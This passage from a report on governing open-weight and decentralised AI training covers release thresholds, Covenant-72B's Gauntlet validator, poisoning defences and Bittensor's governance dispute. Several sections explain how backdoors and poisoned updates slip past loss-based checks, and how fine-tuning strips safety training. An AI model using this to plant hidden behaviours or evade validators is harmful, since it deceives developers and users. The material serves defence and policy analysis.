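The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much risk society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the first amount exceeds the second. Tse and colleagues offer no formula for this and ask for an overall judgement.

They set the threshold lower for open weights because three of the dimensions change on release. The model can end up in any environment, every kind of attacker gets it at once, and fine-tuning can increase its capabilities. If, for example, a score of 70 on a hacking test marks the point of danger and fine-tuning can add 10 points, an open model that scores 60 is already at the limit, even before allowing for its wider range of users. Most of those users could not fine-tune the model themselves, but a single professional team can remove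 the safeguards and publish a version that everyone else can run.

Tse and colleagues do not say how large the margin should be. They accept that it could shrink if open models help defenders enough, by letting them build local protections faster and depend less on a few suppliers. The same model would then be acceptable in a well-prepared society but not in a badly prepared one. But a published model reaches both, and they do not explain whose resilience should count.

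The developer then looks for early-warning signs at each stage of the model's life. Before training, it considers how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards, a gap that research suggests grows with the model's size. Before release, it attacks its own model and assesses the marginal risk. It should repeat the relevant tests whenever it materially changes the data, the training methods, the model's use of tools or the planned form of release. Outsiders should also audit any model that surpasses the best closed ones, while a model well below them needs only simplified checks.

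The results place the model in one of three zones. The developer may release a green model in full, provided the risk stays acceptable even for versions deliberately modified to be harmful. A yellow model's risk is tolerable only with additional measures, so the developer restricts access or widens it in stages, perhaps by starting with vetted researchers or offering the model through its own service while it decides whether to release the weights. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages like this. If a model crosses a red line, such as a specified level of capability for cyberattacks or biological weapons, the developer must reduce the risk and assess it again before releasing the model.

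Openness makes the most difference in the yellow zone. The company behind a closed model can keep it in that zone indefinitely by checking customers' identities and filtering the model's output. A developer planning an open release can use such measures only until it publishes the weights. After that, according to Tse and colleagues, the only remaining protection is the model's safety training, which a small number of harmful examples can undo. Staged release therefore gives the developer time to find problems, but publishing the weights at the end is as irreversible as publishing them immediately.

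If a model turns out to be red after its weights are public, Tse and colleagues say the response must shift to the wider ecosystem. Hosting platforms can check who downloads the model and monitor its use. Researchers can trace modified copies back to the original through hidden marks in the weights or similarities between models. Developers and platforms can share warnings, and defenders can prepare for the attacks the model makes possible. These measures slow the harm or help people deal with it, but they can't retrieve private copies, and people with some skill can defeat the tracing methods.

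Tse and colleagues, building partly on work by the Partnership on AI, spread responsibility across four roles. The main duties, and the points at which each one loses its grip, are roughly these:

| Role | Main duties | Where its influence ends |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Filter training data, test the worst case, document the model, choose how to release it | Cannot see or correct copies that others run |
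| Adapter, who modifies the model | Govern its own changes and watch for damage to safeguards | Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards unnoticed |
| Host, which distributes or runs the model | Check users, monitor use, make documentation available | Has no access to copies held elsewhere |
| Deployer, who builds a product on it | Monitor the product and add filters | Can remove the filters as easily as add them |

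This arrangement has an advantage over relying on the developer alone, because a deployer knows what the product is for and a host can see which models people are sharing. But the framework is only guidance, and one of the two organisations that wrote it develops models that the framework covers. Tse and colleagues also leave open who is responsible when somebody modifies a model to do harm.

### Tiered release and overlapping authorities

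In July 2025, the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels research organisation, proposed a stricter rule in *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). Developers would have to show credible evidence that they can manage a model's risks before opening it, and access would widen in tiers as the evidence improves. Tse and colleagues ask developers to weigh the added risk against the added benefit, and accept that organisations with different tolerance for risk will reach different conclusions about the same model.

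Özcan and colleagues also give governments and security agencies a role in enforcement, alongside evaluators who set the standards and developers who follow them. They recognised that practice in 2025 was far from this, writing that a model one company considered too dangerous to open "can be freely published by another with minimal evaluation". Meta had just released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, although the framework did not commit it to publishing one. If participation in a tiered system were voluntary, the least careful developer would still determine what became available.

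Tiered release does little once a model is running on somebody's laptop. For that situation, Sokhansanj (2025), in *Local AI Governance*, turns to polycentric governance, which the political economist Elinor Ostrom and others developed for climate change. In a polycentric system, many authorities with overlapping responsibilities each deal with the part of a problem they can reach and learn from one another's experiments. For AI, these authorities could include national regulators, standards bodies, hosting platforms, professional associations, trade unions and open-source communities. For example, doctors in several countries might agree on rules for medical models, while a platform enforced its own rules for uploads.

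Sokhansanj compares decentralised AI to climate change because in both cases central authority is weak and harms are hard to trace. He proposes an optional layer of software around a model that lets users set their own limits. A therapist could block material that might hurt a vulnerable patient, and parents could restrict what a model discusses with their children. Software could also scan public code repositories for signs that a project is developing something dangerous, and legislators could offer protection from liability to people who follow good practice.

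These tools would help people who want to use a model responsibly, which matters because much harm comes from carelessness. They would do little to stop someone with bad intentions, who can switch the layer off and work outside public repositories. Sokhansanj acknowledges other weaknesses, including the effort of coordinating many authorities, uneven enforcement, capture by industry, and malicious users who look for the most permissive rules. The comparison with climate change also makes the proposal seem somewhat more workable than it is, because a power station is easier to find and measure than a model on a private computer.

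### Duties that nobody enforces

A more basic danger in all these schemes is that everyone will leave the work to somebody else. Sokhansanj notes that people at each point in the AI supply chain tend to assume that somebody earlier has dealt with the ethical questions or that somebody later will. Openness can also lead people to think that oversight is happening without anyone having to do it. He cites interviews with contributors to an open-source deepfake project, who believed that the project's transparency would itself reduce the harm.

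In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed that members report AI incidents and near misses in confidence, inform those affected and publish the lessons. The scheme, described in NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*, could spread warnings faster than the labs did in 2026. But the guidelines are still a draft, and a company with an embarrassing incident would have the strongest reason to stay silent.

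Voluntary duties have some value. François and colleagues observe that where regulation is absent or unsettled, concern for reputation often leads developers to adopt safety measures, and customers and funders can judge developers against a published standard. Centralised labs have also relied on voluntary disclosure, with poor results, but a legislator who wants answers from OpenAI knows whom to summon. One member of Congress whose questions the company refused to answer has promised hearings if his party wins the House. A similar approach could work for a company that develops open-weight models or a platform that hosts them, because each is identifiable, has a business to protect and has some power to prevent harm. It would not work for someone who anonymously removes a model's safeguards and posts the result, or for the people who run that version at home.

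## Whether contributions to a shared training run can be checked

A project may be able to check an anonymous contributor's work even though it is hard to hold that person to account. Permissionless training depends on such checks, because the organisers may never learn who the contributors are. For every contribution, a decentralised project has to establish whether the computer did the work it reported, and it has only minutes to do so before the change becomes part of the model. A centralised lab rarely has this problem, because it runs its own code on machines it owns or rents.

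### One round of training

Covenant-72B, the permissionless model that the company Covenant AI presented in March 2026, shows what there is to check. Its participants, or peers, used a method called SparseLoCo, a relative of DiLoCo that sends much less data. Each round has five steps:

1. Every peer starts from the same shared model. Call its weights θ.
2. Peer r trains its copy on its own share of the data for H steps and ends with slightly different weights, θᵣ.
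3. The peer subtracts one set of weights from the other to get its pseudo-gradient: Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ.
4. It compresses the pseudo-gradient into a much smaller message, cᵣ, and uploads it.
5. All peers download the R accepted messages, average them and make the same update: new θ = θ − α × (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_R) / R.

The number α sets how far the shared model moves. If α is 1 and nobody compresses anything, the new model is the average of the peers' copies.

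Compression discards most of each pseudo-gradient, Δᵣ, so a peer keeps a running record, eᵣ, of what it has not yet sent. It compresses βeᵣ + Δᵣ, where β is 0.95, then sets eᵣ to whatever the message left out. Changes too small to send in one round can therefore build up and go out later. The peer divides the weights into chunks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each, using 2 bits for the size of a change and 12 for its position. Each chunk takes 896 bits, compared with 131,072 if every value were sent at 32 bits, a reduction of about 146 times.

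With H set to 30, a round took 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips spent 94.5 per cent of their time training. INTELLECT-1, a model about a seventh of the size, had taken 8.3 minutes to synchronise, and its chips had spent 82.1 per cent of their time training.

### What the open run produced

Covenant-72B has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At least 70 different peers contributed. In an average round, 24.4 peers submitted work and 16.9 had it accepted, out of a maximum of 20. *Covenant-72B* compares the model's percentage of correct answers with those of two models trained in ordinary data centres: Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and the LLM360 project's K2, which has 65 billion weights and is a different model from Moonshot's Kimi K2.

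| | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
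| HellaSwag (completing a description) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B performs about as well as K2 and somewhat worse than LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on almost twice as much text. The comparison is loose because the three models were also trained on different data. Covenant-72B scored 62.5 on MMLU, below both other models, until a short final training phase on selected material, including instructions, code and mathematics, put it ahead.

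The older decentralised models did far worse. INTELLECT-1, which accepted only approved participants, scored 32.7 on MMLU, where guessing gives about 25. Open participation can therefore produce a usable model, though one well below 2026 standards. The result is weaker evidence about security. The project kept out enough bad work for the model to learn, but the run was not a controlled test and may never have faced a capable saboteur.

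### How Gauntlet scores a contribution

A system called Gauntlet decided whose work to accept. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes its design and an earlier run that used it to train a model with 1.2 billion weights. A participant called a validator scores its peers, and the scores determine whose updates enter the model and how many cryptocurrency tokens each peer earns.

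The main test relies on the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The validator takes a small batch of text, D, and measures the shared model's loss on it, L(θ, D). It then applies one peer's pseudo-gradient with a small step size, s, and measures again:

LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − sΔᵣ, D)

A positive score means the contribution made the model better at predicting that text. For example, if the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.497, the score is 0.003.

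This test alone would reward a peer that copied another peer's good update, or registered under several names and uploaded the same work under each. Gauntlet therefore assigns each peer its own portion of the data in every round. The validator computes the score twice, on text from the peer's portion and on randomly chosen text. A peer that did its own training should usually score higher on the text it trained on, perhaps 0.005 compared with 0.003. A copier should show no such advantage. The validator records a plus or a minus for each comparison and keeps a running average, since a single comparison can go either way by chance.

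Scores also swing a lot from one round to the next, and testing every peer fully would take too much computing. In the earlier run the validators fully tested five peers per round and fed their ranking of those five into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games that builds a lasting estimate of each peer's quality from occasional contests. A peer's final score is this rating multiplied by its running average from the data test, so it has to do well on both.

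The validator runs quick checks on many more peers. It checks whether each update arrived on time and in the right format, and compares a few of the peer's weights with its own to see whether the peer is out of sync. Each failure cuts the peer's running average by a quarter, so five in a row reduce it to 24 per cent of its former value. In simulations, Lidin and colleagues found that a peer that processed twice as much data received a higher rating, while the rating of a peer three steps behind fell quickly.

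### Limiting one oversized update

A peer with a good reputation could still do damage in a single round by sending an enormous update. To limit this, the Covenant-72B training run scaled contributions relative to their median norm (the norm is the overall size of an update).

Suppose that five peers send changes to a model with a single weight. Four are honest and send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1. The fifth sends −100. A plain average gives

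(0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0 + 1.1 − 100) / 5 = −19.2

so one peer has dragged the model a long way in the wrong direction. The sizes of the five updates are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 100, and their median is 1.0. In a simple version of the remedy, the validator rescales every update to that size and keeps its direction:

(1 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 1) / 5 = 0.6

The model now moves in the right direction, but only 60 per cent as far as it would have with five honest peers. Using the median size matters because the attacker's update would have raised the average to 20.8.

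Scaling limits the size of each peer's update, but not its direction or the number of peers who send harmful updates together. If three of the five had sent harmful updates of normal size, the average would have been −0.2. Gauntlet makes rewards rise with the square of the score, so one peer using ten chips earns more than ten peers with one chip each. This discourages people who want tokens from registering many peers, but it has less effect on someone prepared to lose money to damage the model.

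### Useful work and hidden harm

Gauntlet measures whether a contribution helps the model predict ordinary text. This is a sensible definition of useful work, and the test catches laziness, copying, faulty machines and crude sabotage. But a model can get better at predicting ordinary text while also learning a harmful behaviour that ordinary text never triggers.

One such behaviour is a backdoor, which *FedGraph* (2026) defines as a hidden malicious behaviour in a model that works normally on clean inputs but gives the attacker's chosen output when a particular trigger is present. Deliberately corrupting a model through its training data or updates is called poisoning. A loss score can miss a backdoor because it is an average over many passages. If a hidden behaviour affects one passage in a million and raises the loss on that passage by 10, the average loss rises by only 0.00001, which is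 far too little to notice. A validator that tests a few random batches would probably never encounter the trigger.

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect in *OVIG*, a paper on companies that pay someone else to fine-tune a model. They let a dishonest provider alter the training so that the model would give wrong answers on ten chosen examples, and the provider succeeded on all ten. An image classifier's general accuracy went from 93.14 to 93.06 per cent and its loss from 0.203 to 0.204. The accuracy of a language model with 4 billion weights changed by 0.024 percentage points. These results show that normal average performance is poor evidence against targeted tampering. However, the provider controlled the whole training process, whereas a peer in Covenant-72B supplied about a seventeenth of an average update, so we can infer little from the experiment about how easily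 one peer could do the same.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that risks remain, including malicious behaviour that the incentive system fails to detect and a single bad update that arrives before the validator can mark its sender down. Covenant-72B's published benchmarks would not settle whether either had happened, because they measure knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and the ability to follow instructions.

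Gauntlet protects the model from its contributors, but even better detection would not make the model safe for the public. If every peer worked honestly on text that happened to teach the model something dangerous, they would all still get excellent scores. Finding the danger would take safety testing before release.

### What stayed central

Covenant-72B had open participation, but several parts of the project depended on a few people or companies. The validator chose the contributors in each round. Gauntlet runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that Covenant AI has since left. Bittensor allows several validators to score peers and combines their scores to calculate rewards. However, in the implementation that Lidin and colleagues describe, the validator with the most tokens staked supplied both the list of top peers and the saved copies of the model that newcomers started from.

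All updates went through storage run by the internet company Cloudflare. Each peer had its own storage space and gave the others access to it, so peers did not have to connect directly, and every upload had a reliable time stamp. This arrangement also made the run dependent on Cloudflare.

Peers were also expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre chips, so only those who could buy or rent such a server could join. The developers selected the training text and changed the learning schedule during the run, once because fewer peers had joined than planned and again when progress stalled. After the shared run ended, they fine-tuned the model offline on another 14.8 billion tokens to make the chat version.

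That last step matters for oversight because an identifiable team, rather than the anonymous peers, could decide whether to use it to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. The central parts of the run were weaknesses in terms of decentralisation, but they also gave somebody a chance to inspect the work or stop it.

### Why privacy gets in the way of inspection

Gauntlet works because the validator can inspect every contribution. Covenant-72B's peers trained on public web text, so they had little reason to keep their contributions private. But when hospitals train a model on patients' records, the updates they contribute can reveal information about those records.

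Federated learning began with private data of this kind. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed it for phones, whose users' messages and photographs might be too sensitive to collect. Their method, federated averaging, resembles the round described above, except that a central server runs it and gives more weight to participants with more data. If participant k has nₖ of the n training examples and its local training produces weights wₖ, the new model is

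w = (n₁/n)w₁ + (n₂/n)w₂ + … + (n_K/n)w_K

The method gives a hospital with 3,000 records three times as much weight as one with 1,000. It needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than sharing updates after every training step.

Keeping the records at the hospital does not fully protect them if the server can study the hospital's update. Secure aggregation prevents this by giving the server the total of the updates without revealing any single one. *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) explains the central idea: each pair of participants agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts.

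Take three hospitals, A, B and C, whose updates are 5, 7 and 3. A and B agree on 20, A and C on 11, and B and C on 4. The hospitals then send:

- A: 5 + 20 + 11 = 36
- B: 7 − 20 + 4 = −9
- C: 3 − 11 − 4 = −12

The server adds these up and gets 15, the correct total, because every random number appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The messages themselves tell it nothing useful. (Real systems use very large random numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that a masked update looks like pure noise.)

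If a hospital loses its connection halfway through, its masks no longer cancel. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) deals with this by having participants give one another pieces of their secrets in advance. If enough participants stay connected, they can use these pieces to reconstruct the missing masks. Each participant also adds a private mask, so that the server cannot declare a slow hospital missing, recover its shared masks and then read its update when it arrives. A version of the protocol works even if up to a third of the devices drop out, and it less than doubles the data they send.

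Suppose that C is malicious and submits 3,000 instead of 3. The server receives a total of 3,012. It may detect an error, but it cannot identify who is responsible, and if C had submitted 6, it would not have detected anything. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that secure aggregation in general has this problem, because encryption lets an attacker submit any erroneous values and the server often has no test data to detect their effect. Gauntlet's main tests would not work here because they all require the validator to examine an individual participant's update.

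Researchers have tried to recover some of the lost oversight by splitting the server's work between two servers. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025) describes a design in which one server holds the masked updates and the other holds the masks. Together they calculate each update's size and how closely its direction matches that of a reference update, without either server seeing the update itself. They give zero weight to updates that point away from the reference and shrink oversized ones. Anyone who had both the masked updates and the masks could subtract the masks to recover the updates, so participants need two operators they trust not to share what they hold. For hospitals, these might be a regulator and a university.

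### Defences against poisoned updates

If the server can see the updates, it can replace the plain average with a rule that is harder to manipulate. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes the main families of such rules. Krum selects the update closest to its neighbours. Other rules take the median of the proposed changes to each weight, or discard the highest and lowest proposals and average the rest. In the five-peer example, the median of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and −100 is 1.0, so the attack would have had no effect. *EIFL* (2026) adds FLTrust, in which the server judges the updates against a small, clean dataset that it keeps.

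These rules assume that honest updates resemble one another and that harmful ones stand out, but both assumptions can fail. A children's hospital will send unusual updates because it has unusual patients, and Krum may treat it as an attacker. *ProDiGy* (2025) finds that such differences between participants make harmful updates harder to tell from honest ones, and that attackers who coordinate can exploit this further. Covenant-72B's peers drew on a common pool of web text, so their honest updates were probably easier to compare.

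When language models are fine-tuned this way, even an honest participant may introduce poison by training on data it collected without checking. *ProtegoFed* (2026) reports that a small fraction of poisoned data, or a small fraction of affected participants, was enough for a highly effective backdoor. A detector built for centralised training missed every poisoned example at one participant and raised many false alarms at another. The detector works by comparing examples, and each participant can compare only its own.

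#### Watching the traffic between workers

At the startup Pluralis Research, each worker holds only some of the model's layers and passes intermediate results along a chain, so the validator has no complete updates to compare, and one worker's bad output corrupts the work of everyone after it. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) places trusted verifiers between the stages. Each verifier keeps a running average of the signals that pass through it and measures in four ways how far each new signal departs from that average. A worker that goes slightly beyond the normal range gets a mark and is removed after five marks, although some are forgiven after 100 clean steps in a row. A worker whose signal departs extremely from the average is removed immediately.

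In the main experiment, 128 workers trained a model with 600 million weights, and a quarter of the workers at each stage were malicious. Without protection, some attacks raised the final loss from about 3.8 to between 7 and 12, which means the model had learned very little. With verifiers, the loss stayed between 3.81 and 3.84 under all twelve attacks that corrupted the signals workers send forward through the model.

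SENTINEL's results were less consistent for the signals that travel backwards to adjust the weights. It missed four of the twelve kinds of manipulation completely, and the loss rose to between 3.89 and 3.99. In the largest test, with 176 workers and 4 billion weights, it identified 69 per cent of the malicious workers, and about 95 per cent of the workers it flagged were malicious. The final loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 in a run without attackers.

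Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that undetected interference does little harm, and they prove that it can shift the result only by an amount proportional to the detection threshold. This is reassuring if the worry is that somebody will ruin the training run. But the proof and the experiments concern only whether training converges and how low the loss gets, so they don't rule out a targeted behaviour that barely affects the loss, which is also a gap in Gauntlet. SENTINEL also assumes that the verifiers are trustworthy, that honest workers handle the first and last layers, and that attackers are a minority at every stage.

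Some newer designs do not yet check contributions. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) give each block of a model its own training goal, so that a worker needs memory for only one block. They ran the system across three computers on the public internet with one worker per block, so there was no second update for any block to compare with the first. They leave validation and incentives for later engineering.

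#### Repeating part of the work

A stricter approach is to repeat some of the training and see whether the result matches. OVIG, a system built by Su and colleagues, does this for outsourced fine-tuning. The customer publishes the starting model, the data and the exact procedure. The provider trains the model, saves its state at regular intervals, and records a digital fingerprint of these states on a blockchain so that it cannot change them later. A committee then repeats the training for some of the intervals, which are chosen at random only after the fingerprint is recorded.

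Honest replays of training never match the original exactly, because different chips round numbers differently. Su and colleagues measured this variation on ten types of graphics processor and set a boundary around it. An attack that succeeded 86 per cent of the time on a language model without the check changed none of the targeted answers when the attacker stayed within the boundary, even though the attacker knew where it was. Boundaries set under one configuration and tested under another wrongly rejected at most 1.1 per cent of honest training intervals. Replaying 5 per cent of the training increased the computing required by 14.3 per cent, in a test that adjusted only about 25 million of the model's 4 billion weights.

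The perfect record applies only to intervals that the committee replays. The cost calculation assumes a run of 500 intervals, of which the committee checks 25. A provider that tampers with 20 intervals has about a 65 per cent chance of getting caught, but one that tampers with a single interval has only a 5 per cent chance. OVIG compensates for this by requiring a deposit, which a provider loses if caught cheating. To deter a provider who stands to gain $100,000 from one undetected change, the deposit would have to be around $1.9 million, leaving aside the provider's fee and any savings on computing. That could work between companies, but a volunteer could not afford it, and a hostile government might be willing to lose the money.

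Replay also requires the committee to have access to the training data, which rules it out for most patient records. It confirms only that the provider followed the published procedure, so if the published data are poisoned, a correct replay will reproduce the poisoning.

### Accepting text instead of updates

Prime Intellect avoided much of this difficulty in training INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, by not accepting updates from strangers. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Most of the computing goes into producing the attempts. Prime Intellect let anyone do that part, and a cluster it trusted used the results to update the weights. The outside workers did about four and a half times as much computation as the training cluster.

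A worker could cheat by using a smaller model to write its answers. To prevent this, the worker's software stores a compact record of the model's internal state every 32 tokens, using a technique called TOPLOC. A validator feeds the finished text through the correct model and checks that its internal states match the record. This can be up to 100 times faster than writing the text, because a model can read a whole passage at once but has to write it one token at a time. Making the records slowed the workers by about 1 per cent.

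Validators also check that each worker attempted the problems assigned by a formula based on its address and the current step, which prevents it from picking easy ones. An answer must either reach the maximum length or end where the model was reasonably likely to stop, which catches workers who cut answers short to save money. Reported rewards must fall within set limits, though this is a weaker check than recalculating them. If a file fails, the system rejects it, penalises the worker and removes that worker from the pool.

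These checks give a dishonest participant much less opportunity to cheat than Gauntlet does, because the worker chooses neither the problems nor the model and never updates the weights. They also require more central control. Prime Intellect's own machines performed every update, and it relied on trusted validators, relay servers to distribute each new version, and a central service that assigned the work. Jaghouar and colleagues planned to replace that service with a peer-to-peer system. As it stood, INTELLECT-2 combined an open market for computing power with centrally run training, so anyone worried about the resulting model could have taken their concerns to Prime Intellect.

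### Keeping contributions separate

All the systems discussed so far blend participants' contributions together. If a project later discovers that one participant's data were poisoned, stolen or wrong, it has no practical way to remove that participant's influence from the weights. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) keeps the contributions separate. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, led the project with several universities.

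FlexOlmo starts from a public model with 7 billion weights. Each data owner copies certain layers to make an "expert" and trains it on private data alongside the original layers, which stay frozen. Because every owner trains against the same frozen model, the experts can later be combined into one model without joint training or data sharing. Each owner also produces a short numerical description of the kind of text its expert handles. A component called a router uses these descriptions to select the experts that process each token.

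The researchers tested this with seven collections of text that stood in for private data, such as news, code and academic papers. The combined model had 37 billion weights and averaged 52.4 over 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. In a smaller comparison, FlexOlmo's separate training scored lower than joint training, with 47.8 against 51.5 for a model trained on all the data together using twice the computing power.

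To withdraw a contribution, the operator deletes the expert and its entry in the router. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same on unrelated tasks. Averaged training does not allow a contribution to be removed this way. With separate experts, a project can also test each one before adding it and trace a problem to the person who supplied it. Testing could miss a backdoor in an expert, as it could in any other model, and the experiments did not include a malicious contributor.

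An expert can also leak some of its owner's data. The researchers gave three models the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents and counted how many each completed almost word for word. The rate was 0.1 per cent for the public model, 1.6 per cent for a separate model trained on the mathematical data, and 0.7 per cent for FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert. The researchers expect other data to leak less, but advise owners of sensitive records to use training methods with a formal privacy guarantee.

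The Allen Institute has published FlexOlmo's weights, so it could drop a faulty expert from its next release but not from copies that people had already downloaded.

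## Who can change, halt or regulate a decentralised training network

Even a network that catches every bad contribution needs somebody who can change its rules or stop it in an emergency. Many decentralised projects promise that no single person or group has that power. Bittensor, the blockchain network on which Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B, is a good test of that promise because it has had a large theft and a public dispute over who is in charge.

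Bittensor records who owns its currency, TAO, on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. The network consists of subnets, each of which pays participants for one kind of work, such as training a model. *Understanding Bittensor's Path to Full Decentralization* (Miller, 2026) reports 128 active subnet teams in June 2026. Subnets get their income from newly issued tokens, called emissions. A training project on Bittensor therefore depends on whoever controls the ledger's software and the computers that keep it, and on the market for its tokens.

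### The theft of July 2024

On 22 May 2024 an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a fake version of Bittensor's software to PyPI, the public library of Python packages. According to *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024) by Manifold, a company that works on the network, the attacker had changed only the file that handles users' wallets. The thefts began on 2 July at 7:06 p.m. UTC. The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* reports that the Opentensor Foundation, the organisation behind Bittensor, noticed unusual transfers at 7:26. At 7:41 it put the network's validators behind a firewall and switched the chain to "safe mode". Rekt News (2024) explains that the chain kept adding blocks to its ledger but processed no transactions. By then the attacker had stolen about 32,000 TAO, worth roughly $8 million.

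The foundation stopped the chain 15 minutes after it noticed the problem. It might take much longer to notice a harmful training run than stolen money, which is easy to spot on a public ledger. The foundation also acted alone and froze everyone's transactions, including those of people who had never installed the fake package. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Bittensor wallets drained* contrasts this unilateral halt with the promise on Bittensor's website that "no single entity is a sole authority".

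Manifold and another team, independent of the foundation, also responded by trapping some of the stolen funds and stopping the attacker from moving more out through a bridge, a service that transfers tokens between blockchains. They could help with the recovery, but only the foundation could stop the whole chain.

The theft also showed that a decentralised network can have a central weak point outside its governance, because its users may all install the same software from the same place. Bittensor's software was compromised again in March 2026, when the security company StepSecurity found a backdoor in version 4.0.2 of its wallet package. That version stayed available for a little over two days.

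### Covenant AI's accusations

On 9 April 2026, a month after Covenant AI presented Covenant-72B, its founder Sam Dare announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. He accused the network's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of controlling it while pretending that nobody did. The Block reported the accusations in *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) and the reply Steeves posted the next day in *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

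| Dare's accusation | Steeves's reply |
|---|---|
| Steeves suspended emissions to Covenant AI's subnets | He has no power to do so. He sold some of his tokens in the subnets because they were not running, and any holder's sale affects emissions in the same way |
| He removed the team's power to moderate its own channels | He temporarily stopped Dare from deleting criticism, and later restored the ability |
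| He deprecated the subnets' infrastructure | He was not sure what this meant |
| He timed large, visible token sales to put pressure on the company | The sales came to less than 1 per cent of what he had invested in Dare's teams |
| He controls the three keyholders who can change the network, and makes changes without consensus | He did not respond to this |

The two accounts partly agree on emissions. Steeves denied having a special switch for emissions but accepted that his sales changed what the subnets received. A co-founder with large holdings can therefore reduce a project's income by trading, without any administrative power. No one has yet proved that these sales did serious damage or that he meant them as punishment.

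The last accusation matters most for oversight. On the day Dare left, a new site called Tao Papers published what it described as internal documents and blockchain evidence from whistleblowers. According to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, the site claims that 38 of the network's 41 upgrades between 2023 and 2026 came from infrastructure that Steeves controlled, and that the other two keyholders signed within minutes, without public discussion. Nobody has publicly verified this. Even if it is accurate, a lead developer might normally prepare most upgrades, and the quick signatures would show that the other keyholders rarely deliberated in public, but not that they were unable to refuse.

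Dare had interests of his own. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a post on a blockchain company's blog, reports that he sold tokens within hours of the announcement, and The Block reports that TAO fell from $338 to $285 in two hours. The subtitle of TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* raises the question of whether his departure was principled or a "rug pull", in which insiders cash out and leave other investors with the losses. But his motives do not affect who held the keys, and there is better evidence on that question than either man's word.

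### What the governance documents establish

Bittensor's own documentation confirms that a small group controlled the network. Bittensor's *Governance* (2024) describes an arrangement in which three employees of the foundation, known as the Triumvirate, proposed changes, and a Senate of leading delegates had to approve them by majority. According to a later version of *Governance*, by mid-2026 the developers had removed the Senate from the software and there was no voting on the chain. The Triumvirate held "sudo", the administrator's power to change anything, and could use it with any two of its three keys. In documentation from around the time of the dispute, Bittensor described this as a "centralized model" that had helped to get the network started.

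Steeves had admitted much the same, according to TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor's Novelty Search*. When he announced that he had stepped down as the foundation's chief executive, he said the chain was not fully decentralised because the foundation still paid for infrastructure and ran key nodes. Dare was right about the structure, but his claim that Steeves directs the other keyholders remains an allegation. If Steeves holds one key, as the Tao Papers account implies, he needs only one other keyholder to agree with him.

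The foundation has designed a replacement. About 20 appointed community members would propose changes, and the Triumvirate would have seven days to approve each one by two votes to one. Each approved change would then go to a vote of up to 32 reviewers, made up of the owners of the 16 leading subnets and the 16 validators with the most tokens behind them. The change would take effect at once if 75 per cent of them voted for it and would fail if 51 per cent voted against it. Otherwise it would take effect automatically after one to two days.

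That default favours the people who make the proposals. With a full set of reviewers, 17 would have to organise against a change within two days to stop it. All the reviewers would be subnet owners or large token holders, with a financial interest in the network. Their review could restrain the Triumvirate, but it would give no say to anyone a model trained on Bittensor might harm.

The launch of Bittensor's voting system has been delayed. The 19 June version of Bittensor's *Governance* (2026) gave 24 June as the launch date, although Taostats' *Governance* (2026) had noted on 11 June that the code was unfinished. Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) still listed the system as undeployed in August and warned that the review stage would add no check on the Triumvirate until somebody filled the review seats. Bittensor's *Releases*, whose latest entry is dated October, does not list the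 voting system among its upgrades. It does list new rules on who owns a subnet, which Steeves had promised on the night Covenant AI left. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* describes a plan for the foundation to hand over its powers and dissolve. Miller gives December 2027 as the expected date for full decentralisation.

### The price of being able to stop

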